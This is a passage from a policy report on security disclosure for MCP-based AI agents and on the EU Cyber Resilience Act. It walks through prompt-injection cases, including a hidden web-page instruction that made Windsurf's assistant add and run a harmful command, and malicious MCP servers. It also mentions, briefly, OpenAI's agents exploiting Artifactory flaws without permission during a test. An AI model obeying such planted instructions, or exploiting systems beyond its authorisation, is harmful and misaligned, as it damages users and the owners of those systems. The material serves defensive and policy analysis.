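The list gives Bisheng and Jaaz the same CVE number, so the ten products have only nine between them. This is probably a mistake, and someone who looked up the number for one product could find a record about the other.

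### The two positions

OX calls the behaviour an architectural flaw in the official SDKs, which every product built on them inherits. It made more than 30 disclosures to individual projects, and argues that one change by Anthropic would have protected them all. It suggested that the SDKs accept only commands from an approved list, or start only servers declared in a manifest. Its researchers told ITPro that "developers are not security engineers", so tens of thousands of them can't each be expected to find and handle the same danger.

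Anthropic replied, "We do not consider this a valid security vulnerability", because a user has to approve the change to the settings file before anything runs. According to OX, Anthropic also called the stdio design a secure default and said that developers were responsible for checking input. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* says that LangChain also left the checks to whoever writes the application, and that the makers of FastMCP, a popular MCP framework, replied that stdio starts a program by design. The makers of the code editor Cursor pointed out that its users must accept any edit to the settings. According to *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)* on bdtechtalks, the maintainers argue for flexibility because a universal standard should put few limits on what developers can build.

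Anthropic's point about approval is sound for a desktop program like Cursor, but not for GPT Researcher, where a stranger may enter the command and the machine's owner never sees a request for approval. It doesn't fit Windsurf either. According to bdtechtalks, a web page could contain a hidden instruction for that editor's AI assistant to add a harmful command to the settings file, and Windsurf saved the edit and ran the command without asking. OX names five coding tools as vulnerable, including Claude Code, but says only Windsurf's users could be attacked without taking any action.

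OX's remedies have problems too. An approved list would need to include launchers such as `npx`, which downloads a package and runs it, because many MCP servers start that way. An attacker could then publish a malicious package and use `npx` to run it. OX got around Upsonic's existing approved list through the arguments to `npx` and `npm`. A software developer commenting below Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability* makes the broader objection that somebody who controls both the command and the server can move the harmful code into the server. A manifest would be stronger, because text from a web form could then choose a server but not write a command. But it would break products that let users add their own servers. No SDK change protects a product until its developers install the new version.

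OX's list includes CVEs for individual products but none for the SDKs, which is consistent with the CVE programme's counting rule. LiteLLM, Bisheng and DocsGPT repaired their products without any change to the protocol, so it can evidently be used safely. But the rule doesn't account for how easy the mistake is to make, and OX has the better argument on that point. So many separate teams have passed untrusted text to the same function that it could at least be made harder to misuse. For example, the SDKs could require developers to switch on a separate, plainly named option before running any command they had not fixed in advance. An attacker could still exploit a product with the option switched on, but its developers would have made that choice knowingly, and a reviewer could search the code for the option.

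### How many systems were exposed?

OX's headline figures are 150 million downloads, more than 7,000 publicly reachable servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. The download count is a poor measure of exposure, because automated build systems download the same package repeatedly and most products that include an SDK never let outsiders write commands. The Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement of July put downloads of the main SDKs at close to half a billion a month, a rate that reaches 150 million in about nine days.

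An internet scan can count the 7,000 publicly reachable servers, but they are not necessarily all open to attack. The figure of "up to" 200,000 is nearly 29 times as large and is an upper limit at best, and OX does not explain alongside the claim how it arrived at the number.

OX's direct tests are better evidence. Its researchers ran commands on six live services with paying customers, and placed a harmless test component in nine of the 11 MCP registries they tried. The registry test shows that most of those registries would accept a hostile server, but not how many people would install one. OX also has a commercial interest, since it used the same publication to announce features that detect this pattern. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads*, Kevin Curran, a professor of cybersecurity at Ulster University, said the research exposed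 "a shocking gap". He was giving an opinion on the design and had not checked the numbers.

### What the protocol's stewards have changed

Part of the danger was known well before OX published. In July 2025, Delimarsky (2025), an Anthropic employee, proposed a rule in *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation*. It requires programs that let users add a local server with one click to show the full command, warn that it may be dangerous and wait for the user to agree. The proposal is now final. It would not clearly have covered Windsurf, where the agent edited the settings file without anyone clicking.

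After OX's first report, Anthropic changed its security policy to advise caution with stdio. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* now explains in more detail that the SDK does not protect the agent software from a malicious local server, because running the server already gives it control. It states that "The SDK's stdio transport is not a sandbox," so anyone who wants to run local servers with fewer privileges has to arrange the isolation. The protocol's security guidance recommends, but does not require, a sandbox with minimal privileges for local servers, whereas the consent rule is compulsory.

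The protocol's largest revision since its launch came out on 28 July 2026. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no change to how stdio starts a server, but the revision tightened sign-in to remote servers. A client must now check which authorisation server sent a reply, when the reply names one, and must not reuse one authorisation server's credentials with another. In *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, Kale (2026) argues that the revision as a whole moves security enforcement from the protocol to developers, which is the division of labour OX had objected to.

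The process for handling reports has changed more than the code. Under the current policy, maintainers who receive a report about one SDK check whether the others have the same flaw, so that all the fixes can be released together. This would have been useful to OX, which found the same behaviour in the Python, TypeScript, Java and Rust versions. If the flaw is in the specification, the maintainers discuss it with the specification's maintainers. The policy sets no deadline for that discussion, and nobody outside the project has a say in the result.

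A Security Interest Group also began work in June. Model Context Protocol's *Security Charter* names two facilitators, both from Anthropic, and participants from GitHub, Nordstrom, Saxo Bank and Broadcom. The group's first agenda listed disclosure for the SDKs as "in progress" and supply-chain integrity as open, with nobody leading it. By November, according to the Model Context Protocol website, the group had become the first place to take security topics and a contact point for people who can't reach the right maintainer. Governance has moved to a foundation, but Anthropic still maintains the reference SDKs, so if a researcher disputes one of its decisions, Anthropic staff may well both defend the decision and hear the appeal.

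### OpenCode: a fix without a notice

Pillar Security followed the usual practice at first, reporting OpenCode's sign-in flaw through GitHub's private channel and sending Anomaly, OpenCode's maker, everything needed to reproduce the attack. Anomaly replied a month later that malicious servers were outside its threat model. It fixed the flaw in version 1.18.33 on 28 September, without a CVE or an advisory. Pillar published the details on 19 October.

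Every OpenCode version from 1.0.137 to 1.18.32 had the flaw, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Users had no public warning for the three weeks between the fix and Pillar's report, but because OpenCode is open source, attackers could see what the fix changed by comparing the versions before and after it.

To fix the flaw, OpenCode began to check that a sign-in address started in an acceptable way, such as with `https`. An attacker can still put a command inside an otherwise valid `https` address, so the more important fix was an update to another package, which had been passing the address to PowerShell without proper quoting. Without an advisory to explain this, the developer of a similar agent might copy only the visible check and remain vulnerable.

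Anomaly's threat model is hard to reconcile with the Model Context Protocol's own guidance, which treats malicious servers as a danger that clients must handle and forbids clients to open a server's address through a shell such as PowerShell. In 2025 the security company JFrog had already disclosed nearly the same mistake in mcp-remote, a program that connects agents to remote servers. 8kSec shows that this earlier flaw received an identifier, CVE-2025-6514, whose description mentions "untrusted MCP servers". Anomaly's similar flaw led to no public record, mainly because of how the vendor had defined its responsibilities.

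The table shows what a scanner that relies on CVE records could report in each case, assuming that it recognises the product.

| Software | Repaired? | CVE? | What the user would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, old version | Yes | Yes | An alert, with a version to install |
| Windsurf | Not in OX's list | Yes | An alert, possibly with no version to install |
| MCP SDK | No, intended behaviour | None in OX's list | Nothing |
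| OpenCode before 1.18.33 | Yes | No | Nothing |

The OpenCode case is the easiest to fix. A repaired version already existed, so users could have been safe within minutes of an alert. Without one, a company that had updated OpenCode for some other reason would be safe without knowing it, and a company that postponed routine updates would have had no reason to make an exception. Plugin4Shell left users of Claude Code and Codex in much the same position.

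An alert for the SDK would be less useful. Every product that uses stdio would trigger it, including the many that only ever run a fixed command, and developers would have no new version to install. A tool that checks whether outside text reaches the command would help, and OX now sells this check.

### Proposals for reporting flaws in AI

The most detailed plan for AI flaw reporting predates both cases. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out that flaw reporting is much less organised for general-purpose AI systems than for ordinary software. They propose a standard report form and rules of conduct for researchers. They want AI companies to accept reports about a wide range of flaws, including harmful model behaviour, and to promise not to take legal action against people who follow the rules. They also want shared infrastructure that passes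 each report to everyone it affects, because a prompt that gets past the safeguards of one company's model often works on another's.

That last proposal would have helped OX, which had to contact more than 30 projects about the same behaviour. A coordinating body could have sent one report to all of them and recorded their answers in one place, though it could not have made Anthropic change the protocol.

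Adoption has been partial. The CVE programme's ordinary records now cover some flaws that work through a model's behaviour, such as the one in Windsurf, where the attack succeeds only if the model follows a hidden instruction. But a CVE record describes a product and its affected versions, which suits an editor that runs a command without the user's approval better than a model that occasionally follows malicious instructions on a web page.

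In June 2025, OpenAI published a policy on how it reports flaws it finds in other people's software. The policy is useful to maintainers, but Longpre and colleagues had in mind reports that outsiders make to AI laboratories. The MCP project's private reporting channels and its checks across SDKs are closer to that, though they cover only the project's own specification and code.

### A contact for every component

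Suppose the web shop finds that its coding agent sometimes runs commands from bug reports. The cause might be in the model, the database skill, the file server, the agent software or the bug tracker, and each has a different owner. The shop would need to know whom to tell before it knew which component was at fault.

The MCP specification and every official SDK accept private vulnerability reports. The project's example servers are not eligible for them, because their Model Context Protocol *Security Policy* classes them as teaching examples. Anthropic's filesystem server, the real counterpart of the shop's file server, is one of these examples. People run it with access to real files, so its flaws can still harm them even though it is labelled an example.

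Registries could require a security contact from every publisher and show it beside the version number, and a bill of materials could include it. Many publishers of small skills will not answer, so the registry would need to act as a second contact and publish a warning itself after an agreed time. The shop could first contact the company that supplies its agent software, which can see how the components interact and is likely to have better contacts than a customer.

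### When the maintainer says it is intended

A maintainer who rejects a report as intended behaviour usually closes it and does nothing more. That decision may be correct, but other developers still need to know about it. The maintainer could publish a short notice describing the behaviour, when it becomes dangerous and what precautions it expects others to take, without conceding that there was a vulnerability. If Anthropic had published such a notice for stdio when it first replied to OX, the makers of GPT Researcher and Jaaz could have checked their own web forms.

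Readers would soon ignore notices if every powerful function had one, since any programming language can run commands. One sensible trigger for a notice would be several CVEs in separate products that trace back to the same documented behaviour, as happened here. Someone other than the original designers should then review the design, with a deadline for a response. The MCP project's Security Interest Group could do this if it had more members from outside Anthropic.

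Threat models also need to be visible before anyone reports a flaw. Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* describes how Claude Code ran the settings in a project's new branch after the user had approved an earlier one. The reply to the report was that approval covers the whole repository, so a malicious branch or pull request is outside the threat model of the approval prompt. This rule is coherent, but a user who approves a folder may not realise that the approval also covers a stranger's later pull request. A sentence in the prompt would tell them.

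### Behaviour that occurs only sometimes

A maintainer usually confirms a flaw by following the finder's steps and getting the same result. With a language model, the same steps may work once in twenty attempts. If an attack succeeds with probability *p* each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* attempts is:

*P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If an attack works 5% of the time, a maintainer who stops after ten attempts has about a 60% chance of missing it. The maintainer would need 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it work. The low success rate is less of an obstacle for the attacker, because if 1,000 agents read the same malicious page, about 50 would be expected to obey it.

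A report about such behaviour should therefore state the exact model version, the agent software and its settings, the full text the model received, how many attempts the finder made and how many succeeded. The maintainer needs to make a similar number of attempts after a repair, because a few runs without a failure are weak evidence that the repair worked. A provider that rents out the model may retire that version before anyone finishes testing, so it would help if providers kept old versions available to investigators for a time.

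The severity of an intermittent flaw depends partly on the software around the model. Windsurf's makers could reduce how often their model obeys hidden instructions, or they could require the user's approval before the editor runs a new command. The second fix is easier to check because it should work every time.

### Telling the operators of connected agents

An advisory reaches people who know they have the component. If the shop's coding agent were an old copy of OpenCode and a malicious server had taken control of it, the planning agent would have received messages from the coding agent, and an agent at the payments firm might have too. The payments firm doesn't use OpenCode, so its scanner wouldn't flag a CVE for OpenCode.

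Only the shop knows which outside agents its own agents talk to, so it would have to pass on the warning, along with the dates of the exposure and the credentials or messages the other company should distrust. EU law sets deadlines for some manufacturers to report flaws, but a maintainer can't notify connected companies it doesn't know about.

Maintainers often give large users early notice so they can prepare, but each extra recipient makes a leak more likely. The shop can usually wait until the fix is public before telling connected operators about the flaw. If someone is already exploiting it, the shop should tell those operators at once that it has disconnected an agent, which it can do without describing the flaw.

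### Protection for researchers

OX ran commands on six companies' live services and put test components into public registries. Such tests produce much stronger evidence than tests on a laboratory copy, but without the owner's permission they may break computer-misuse laws, however careful the researcher is. Since 2022 the United States Department of Justice has directed its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. The policy doesn't bind other countries, and it doesn't prevent a company from suing a researcher or closing the account the research depends on.

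A promise from the component's maker covers only the maker's own systems. In a multi-agent system, a harmless test message sent to one company's agent may travel to the agent of another company, which has made no promise, and cause that agent to act. Researchers could avoid much of this problem by testing on their own accounts with agents that have no outside connections, but they would miss flaws that appear only when real systems interact.

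Both sides could rely on the rules of conduct that Longpre and colleagues propose. A researcher might agree to stop testing once there is proof that a command runs, avoid touching customer data, and keep a log that the owner can inspect. AIR's test skill would have been a harder case under such rules, because it collected the email addresses of people who had never agreed to take part. Companies that connect their agents could write the same protection into their contracts, so a researcher with one company's permission would know which others had also agreed.

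## The EU Cyber Resilience Act applied to AI components

Anthropic and Anomaly each decided for themselves whether to publish an advisory when they fixed the flaws in Claude Code and OpenCode. From 11 December 2027, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Cyber Resilience Act, will normally require companies that sell such products in the European Union to publish the details of a flaw once they have released a fix. The Act is binding, unlike the American guidance on SBOMs, and also contains rules relevant to provenance and isolation.

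The Act covers "products with digital elements", which are hardware and software products that can connect to a device or network, including components sold separately. It applies to anyone who supplies such a product in the EU as part of a commercial activity, even if they are based outside the EU. Most duties fall on the manufacturer, the person or company that develops the product, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name.

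### Manufacturers' duties and when they start

| Subject | Provision | Main requirement | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | Annex I, Part I, point 2(b) | Supply the product with a secure configuration | 11 December 2027 |
| Third-party components | Article 13(5) and (6) | Check that they do not endanger the product, and report flaws to their maintainers | 11 December 2027 |
| SBOM | Annex I, Part II, point 1 | Keep a machine-readable list of at least the top-level dependencies | 11 December 2027 |
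| Handling of flaws | Annex I, Part II, points 2, 4 and 5 | Repair flaws without delay, publish details of repaired ones and run a coordinated disclosure policy | 11 December 2027 |
| Support period | Article 13(8) | Handle flaws for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter | 11 December 2027 |
| Reports to authorities | Article 14 | Report exploited flaws and severe incidents, first within 24 hours | 11 September 2026 |
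| Fines | Article 64 | Up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | 11 December 2027, read literally |

Products already on sale in December 2027 are exempt from the main duties unless their makers later modify them substantially, according to *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers* (2026) on Mondaq, a site that republishes legal commentary. A coding agent that gains new features every few weeks probably won't stay exempt for long. The reporting duty already applies, including to older products.

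The start date for fines is less certain. Only Article 14 and the rules on assessment bodies took effect early so, read literally, the Act would not let authorities impose fines under Article 64 before December 2027. Mondaq's *24-hour Reporting Deadline Under The EU Cyber Resilience Act Now In Effect* (2026) nevertheless warns of fines for late reports without mentioning a delay. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) reports that national market surveillance authorities will enforce the Act, so the start date may depend partly on how each country has set up its penalties.

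A manufacturer's check on a third-party component can be fairly light. In the recitals, which introduce and explain the Act, the EU suggests one or more of four steps, depending on the risk: looking for the CE marking, by which a maker declares that its product complies; reviewing the component's history of security updates; searching a public vulnerability database; or running extra tests. A manufacturer that finds a flaw must tell the maintainer, repair the flaw in its own product and share any fix it has written.

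This could help volunteers whose free components end up in other people's paid products. But a shared fix reaches other users only if the maintainer accepts it, and developers who publish on ClawHub rarely acted on advisories.

### Reporting since September 2026

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, opened its Single Reporting Platform on 11 September 2026, the day the reporting duty began, according to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026). Manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents. A vulnerability is actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it in a system without the owner's permission. A severe incident can be an attack on the manufacturer itself, such as one that puts malicious code into its update channel.

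The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of an exploited flaw or an incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report on an exploited flaw is due 14 days after a fix or workaround is available. For an incident, it is due one month after the 72-hour notification. The reports go to ENISA and to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT), which passes them to its counterparts wherever the product is on sale. The manufacturer must also inform affected users, and sometimes all users.

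Under the European Commission's guidance, the reporting period starts when a first assessment shows with sufficient certainty that somebody is exploiting the flaw (Mondaq, *CRA Reporting Obligations*, 2026). If a customer reports stolen data at 4.30 on a Friday afternoon and the company leaves the ticket until Monday, its report may already be late. However, the company does not need weekend staff, and a message that arrives outside business hours and goes unnoticed does not start the reporting period.

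ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), updated on 15 October, gives no count of the notifications so far. ENISA's first trend report is due within 24 months of the start of reporting, so official figures might not appear until September 2028.

Companies must type each notification into the platform's English-language web form, and a timer can show a notification as overdue before the 72 hours have passed. Until ENISA adds voluntary reporting, researchers such as AIR and customers such as the web shop can't use the platform and have to contact a national CSIRT directly.

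Plugin4Shell and the OpenCode flaw would not have required a report, because researchers found them and nobody has shown that attackers used them. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* (2026) confirms that even a previously unknown flaw does not trigger the reporting duty without evidence of malicious use. A compromise like TanStack's would trigger it if the publisher were a manufacturer. The attack on dforge-mcp happened two days before the duty began. Even if it had happened a week later, the maintainer would have had to report it under the Act only if the server was part of a commercial activity.

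The definition does not clearly cover cases like the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents exploited unknown flaws in Artifactory without OpenAI's permission. If agents did the same today, Artifactory's maker would have to decide whether an AI agent in a test can be a "malicious actor", or whether the term requires a person who means harm. Reporting would be the safer choice, since the flaws would endanger other customers either way.

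### Free skills and paid plugins

Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the Commission's guidance, adopted on 27 July 2026 after a public consultation, is not legally binding. This section applies the Act's general rules to agent components, and a court could interpret some of those rules differently.

A hobbyist who publishes a free skill on ClawHub is outside the Act. Open-source software counts as commercial only if its maker monetises it, and accepting donations without seeking a profit doesn't count as monetising. Charging for the skill would bring the hobbyist under the Act. Selling support for more than it costs, or requiring users to provide personal data for purposes such as advertising, might also do so.

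A skill may not count as software under the Act. Article 3 defines software as the part of an electronic information system that consists of computer code. A skill's script fits that definition, but a SKILL.md file in plain English may not, even though the agent acts on it. Read literally, the definition would let a company sell a set of written instructions without any duties under the Act.

ClawHub, the open registry that attackers used in ClawHavoc, probably has no duties under the Act either, so it would not have to verify publishers, scan uploads or recall installed copies. The European Union explains that hosting software in an open repository or package manager does not by itself put it on the market. A marketplace that only connects buyers and sellers is not responsible as a manufacturer or distributor. A registry that supplies skills commercially may become a distributor, and one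 that sells them under its own brand becomes their manufacturer.

A company that sells a plugin containing scripts or a local MCP server is a manufacturer. The payments firm in the web shop example would probably be one even if it gave its plugin away, because the plugin leads customers to the firm's paid service. The firm would have to list at least the main packages in the plugin's server and fix flaws in all of them, including those that volunteers wrote.

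Five years is a long time for a plugin built for one version of an agent. The firm could choose a shorter support period only if it could justify expecting people to stop using the plugin sooner. A plugin that consists of written skills and a remote server's address is harder to classify, for the same reason as a skill without a script.

### An open-source MCP server kept by a foundation

The Act has a separate category, the open-source software steward, for organisations that look after free software without selling it. OSADL's *What are “Open Source Stewards” in the scope of the CRA?* quotes the definition and concludes that an individual can't be a steward. To qualify, an organisation must provide sustained support for specific open-source products intended for commercial use and ensure that they remain viable. A foundation that maintains an MCP server for businesses fits this description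 well.

According to the European Commission, a steward must have a cybersecurity policy that covers secure development and vulnerability handling, and must cooperate with the authorities. It must also report exploited flaws to the extent that it takes part in development, and severe incidents that involve attacks on the systems it provides for that work. These duties start on 11 December 2027, and authorities can't fine a steward for breaking them.

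A company that builds the foundation's server into a paid product takes on a manufacturer's duties for the server in that product. A volunteer who maintains a server alone and earns nothing from it is neither a manufacturer nor a steward. A component's legal status is therefore a poor indicator of how many people depend on it.

It can also be hard to tell who the steward is. For the official MCP SDKs, it might be the Agentic AI Foundation, Anthropic or both. If Anthropic monetised an SDK, it would be that SDK's manufacturer instead. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* includes an industry complaint that the Commission did not exempt organisations that give a project only incidental support. A company that lends a project some staff time might not know whether it counts as a steward.

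The Eclipse Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, objects that the Act assumes stewards impose policies on projects, although open-source development is usually decentralised. Article 24 partly answers this objection by requiring a policy to "foster" secure development and allowing that policy to reflect the steward's legal and organisational arrangements. A foundation can offer maintainers a private reporting channel and advice on releases without taking control of their decisions. But if the maintainers ignored the policy, the foundation would still have difficulty showing that it worked.

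### A remote MCP server sold as a service

According to Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act’s Reporting Started Last Friday, September 11* (2026), the Act covers software that runs on the user's own system, such as a browser extension, but not necessarily software that a customer only reaches over the internet. A remote service is covered if a product cannot perform one of its functions without it and the product's manufacturer designed the service or took responsibility for its design.

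For the web shop's agents, the bug tracker's MCP server fails the first condition because the agents' makers had nothing to do with it. As a standalone service, it is probably outside the Act. If the tracker company is medium-sized or larger, it may instead fall under NIS2, the EU's directive on network security. NIS2 requires a provider to manage its own security risks but does not require it to give the shop a hash or a list of the server's components.

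But if the tracker company also sells a plugin that needs the server to work, the server would probably be part of that product, and the company would have to include it in its risk assessment. The same server could therefore be in scope for a customer who installs the plugin but not for one who types in the server's address.

In July 2025 the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE asked the Commission to settle such cases. Its paper *Towards clear guidance for remote data processing solutions under the CRA* called for the Act to cover cloud services only when they are integrated into a product. The final guidance still leaves open how the Act overlaps with NIS2, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, so a provider might have duties under both laws for one server.

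Even if the Act covered a tool, it would not prevent a rug pull, in which the provider changes what the tool does after the customer has approved it. A change that raises the security risk can count as a substantial modification, and the provider would then have to assess the product again, but it would not need the customer's approval to make the change.

### A commercial coding agent

The Act clearly applies to Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot because they have versions that run on the user's machine and their makers charge for access. A free download does not exempt an agent if its maker earns money from the model behind it. An agent labelled "beta" can be exempt only for as long as its maker needs to test the software and collect comments.

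The model may be part of the product too. Anthropic designed both Claude Code and the model it uses, and Claude Code can't work without a model, so the remote service that runs the model seems to meet both conditions. If a company instead builds its agent on a rented model that it did not design, the model service would probably be outside the product, although the company would still have to consider the service's risks. Two agents that use the same model could therefore have different legal boundaries.

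Annex I, Part I, point 2(a) poses a harder problem because it requires a product to have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it goes on sale. Every maker of a coding agent knows that hidden instructions sometimes redirect the model. If each such weakness counts as a known exploitable vulnerability, it is hard to see how any maker could legally sell an agent. Authorities are more likely to ask whether the agent as a whole limits what those instructions can do. A sandbox that is on by default would then be useful evidence of compliance, though the Act does not mention sandboxes.

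The recital on third-party components concerns those a manufacturer integrates while designing and developing its product, so it probably doesn't cover skills and servers that users add later. OpenAI, for example, would have to check the packages it ships inside Codex but probably not a skill that the web shop installs six months later. However, the Act does require a risk assessment that takes foreseeable use into account, and it is clearly foreseeable that users will add skills. The maker should therefore secure the way its agent loads skills, even if it never examines the skills themselves.

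The rules on handling vulnerabilities would change some of the outcomes in earlier cases. Annex I requires a manufacturer that has released a security update to publish a description of the vulnerability, its severity and how to identify the affected product. In justified cases, the manufacturer can delay publication until users have had a chance to install the update. Claude Code's unexplained fix for Plugin4Shell would not have met this requirement, and neither would OpenCode's if Anomaly supplies OpenCode commercially. Anomaly could also rely less on its threat model, because Article 3 defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, without reference to the manufacturer's policy.

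Google's decision not to fix Gemini CLI would be harder to defend for a product sold after December 2027. The Act lets a manufacturer limit security updates to its newest version if users can move to that version free of charge and without buying new equipment or software. Google offers Antigravity as the replacement, but it is debatable whether a separate product counts as a newer version of Gemini CLI.

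### Less than isolation by default or provenance tracking

Annex I of the Act requires manufacturers to protect against unauthorised access, limit the attack surface and reduce the effects of incidents, all in proportion to their own risk assessment. No provision requires an agent to start each component without access to files, the network or credentials. A company could argue that approval prompts meet the Annex I requirements, even though prompts do not isolate components. The Act also lets a manufacturer justify why a requirement does not apply and address the remaining risk in other ways, such as warning users. Advice to install only trusted MCP servers might count as such a measure.

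European standards bodies could set a stricter test by writing a standard for agents that requires local servers to start in a sandbox. Under the Act, a product that follows an approved technical standard is presumed to comply. Makers could comply another way, but they would have to show that their method met the Act's requirements.

Sandbox software may face closer scrutiny than the agents it confines. Annex III lists hypervisors and container runtimes, which run virtual machines and containers, among the important products that need a third-party assessment. It has no category for coding agents, so their makers can usually assess them without a third party. Including a container runtime in an agent would not by itself change this, because a product's category depends on its core function.

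The Act is even less demanding on provenance. A manufacturer can meet its duty to examine a component by checking the update history or searching a vulnerability database, without a signature or a build attestation. An SBOM needs to cover only top-level dependencies, so the maker of a product built around the windows-95-web-designer skill could leave out most of the packages it brings in through other skills. Manufacturers have to give the SBOM to market surveillance authorities on request but don't have to publish it, so the web shop might never see it.

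Two provisions relate more closely to provenance. One requires a product to protect programs and settings against unauthorised changes, and an agent that reports one commit while installing another arguably violates it. The other requires manufacturers to distribute updates securely. The Act also allows the Commission to set up voluntary security attestation programmes for open-source software. A company that depends on a component could pay for an attestation, which would assess the component's security but not its origin.

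Annex I also requires automatic security updates by default, where applicable, with a way for users to turn them off. This could conflict with pinning and with a waiting period for new versions. The requirement does not cover components meant mainly for use inside other products, or software for professional networks where an automatic update could disrupt operations. The Act also calls for manufacturers to release security updates separately from new features where technically feasible. A user could then accept a two-line fix without also accepting a new set of tools, which would make updates easier to review.

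### The link to the AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act sets separate cybersecurity requirements for high-risk AI systems. Whether an agent is high-risk depends largely on its purpose. An agent that ranks job applicants for the web shop would normally qualify, while the shop's coding agent would not, even though an attacker could do more damage with the coding agent.

If a high-risk system under the AI Act is also a product under the Cyber Resilience Act, meeting the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act, as far as the maker's declaration of conformity covers it. The risk assessment has to include attacks specific to AI, such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to mislead the model.

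The assessment normally follows the AI Act's procedure. But if a system is also an important or critical product under the Cyber Resilience Act, and the AI Act would let its maker check it internally, the security part of the assessment must follow the Cyber Resilience Act's procedure, which can be stricter.

Neither this shortcut nor the explicit list of AI attacks applies to an ordinary coding agent. Its maker would have to account for poisoned data and hidden instructions because they are real risks to the product. The AI Act separately requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the model and the machines it runs on. Complying with the Cyber Resilience Act does not create a presumption that they have done so.

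### Objections from small makers and security teams

The Act has no general exemption for small companies. A developer who charges two euros for a plugin must write a risk assessment, maintain an SBOM and perhaps provide fixes for five years. Authorities can't fine micro and small enterprises for missing the 24-hour deadline, but the other duties still apply. Eclipse Foundation's *CRA updates* (2026) reproduces a Commission email about an ENISA survey of how prepared small firms feel and what support they want.

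Guidance and support make the rules easier to understand but do little to reduce the cost of five years of repairs. The developer might instead give the plugin away under an open-source licence, and users would then lose the Act's protection even though the code was as risky as before.

Security specialists worry that a central platform holding reports of unpatched flaws would itself be a target. The Act limits what the platform holds by requiring reports only about flaws that attackers already use. A CSIRT can delay sharing a report with other countries if a fix is about to appear or a coordinated disclosure is under way. In particularly exceptional cases, such as when spreading the details would create an imminent high risk, ENISA at first gets only a general description. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, in December 2025 the Commission set more detailed conditions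 for delays.

These limits reduce the risk, but a flaw that one group is quietly exploiting would still be valuable to others, so the platform's security is important. The platform has operated for only two months, which is too short a time to judge how secure it is. The benefit is also unproven, because ENISA has not yet shown how often a report led another country to act in time.

The Act fits multi-agent systems poorly because it assigns duties to the manufacturers of individual products. The web shop combines its agents and their components for its own use and sells none of them, so it isn't a manufacturer under the Act, and each supplier is responsible only for its own part. The European Union did foresee that attacks can spread through several products, and it tells manufacturers to secure even products that connect only indirectly to other devices. The planning agent's maker should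 therefore consider what a compromised server could cause the agent to send to others.

That maker can't assess every combination its customers will build, and the shop could change the risk by connecting a third agent, even if none of the products changed. A consultancy that sold the shop's set of agents under its own name would become the manufacturer of the set and would have to assess how the agents affect one another. The shop has no such duty under the Act when it assembles the same set for itself.

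## Who would carry out each duty when agents cross organisations

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the web shop has no duty to warn other companies when an attacker takes over one of its agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) examines who could act in such cases. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, wrote it for the Australian government.

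### Three tiers of governance

Reid and colleagues sort multi-agent systems by the minimum set of rules that binds any two agents in them. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent and can change or stop any of them. Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules that they negotiate or a platform sets. Each organisation controls only its own agents, and the common rules have to cover what passes between organisations. Open environments have no common authority. An organisation can still restrict its own agents, but anything more depends on standards that others adopt voluntarily.

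A company's tier depends on where it deploys its agents, not on how capable they are. A company can also change tier without noticing. For example, a company whose customer-service agent was built for human customers leaves the singular tier as soon as a customer sends their own agent to use it.

Much of this analysis concerns systems that are only beginning to appear. The companies that Reid and colleagues consulted rarely designed agents to coordinate with one another, even internally. The nearest commercial example of agents buying from agents is Pactum, whose software negotiates with Walmart's suppliers, but people still negotiate on the suppliers' side. The study describes some possible controls and makes no policy recommendations.

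### A purchase that goes wrong

Suppose the web shop has a buying agent that orders packaging from a supplier's sales agent. The sales agent gets its prices from an MCP server that the supplier found in a public registry. An attacker takes over the server's publishing account and releases a version that puts the attacker's bank details into every quote. The buying agent then pays the attacker, although both agents have followed their instructions.

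Somebody now has to trace the false details to the server, cut off the sales agent, warn its other customers and withdraw the server. The table shows who could do this at each tier. In the first column, the shop and the supplier are two divisions of one company.

| Step | One organisation | Shared rules, such as a marketplace | No common authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace the server | The security team, using logs and a bill of materials | The supplier, if the contract requires it to investigate; the marketplace can match both companies' logs | The supplier, if it is willing |
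| Cut off the sales agent | The security team, by revoking its credentials | The marketplace, using a shared identity system and a suspension clause | The supplier; otherwise each buyer can only block it |
| Warn the others | The security team, using message logs | The marketplace, using its trading records and an incident-reporting clause | Anyone who finds out, through a public notice |
| Withdraw the server | The company for its own agents; the registry for new users elsewhere | The marketplace can ban it among members; the registry for new users elsewhere | The registry for new users, with revocation notices that agents check |

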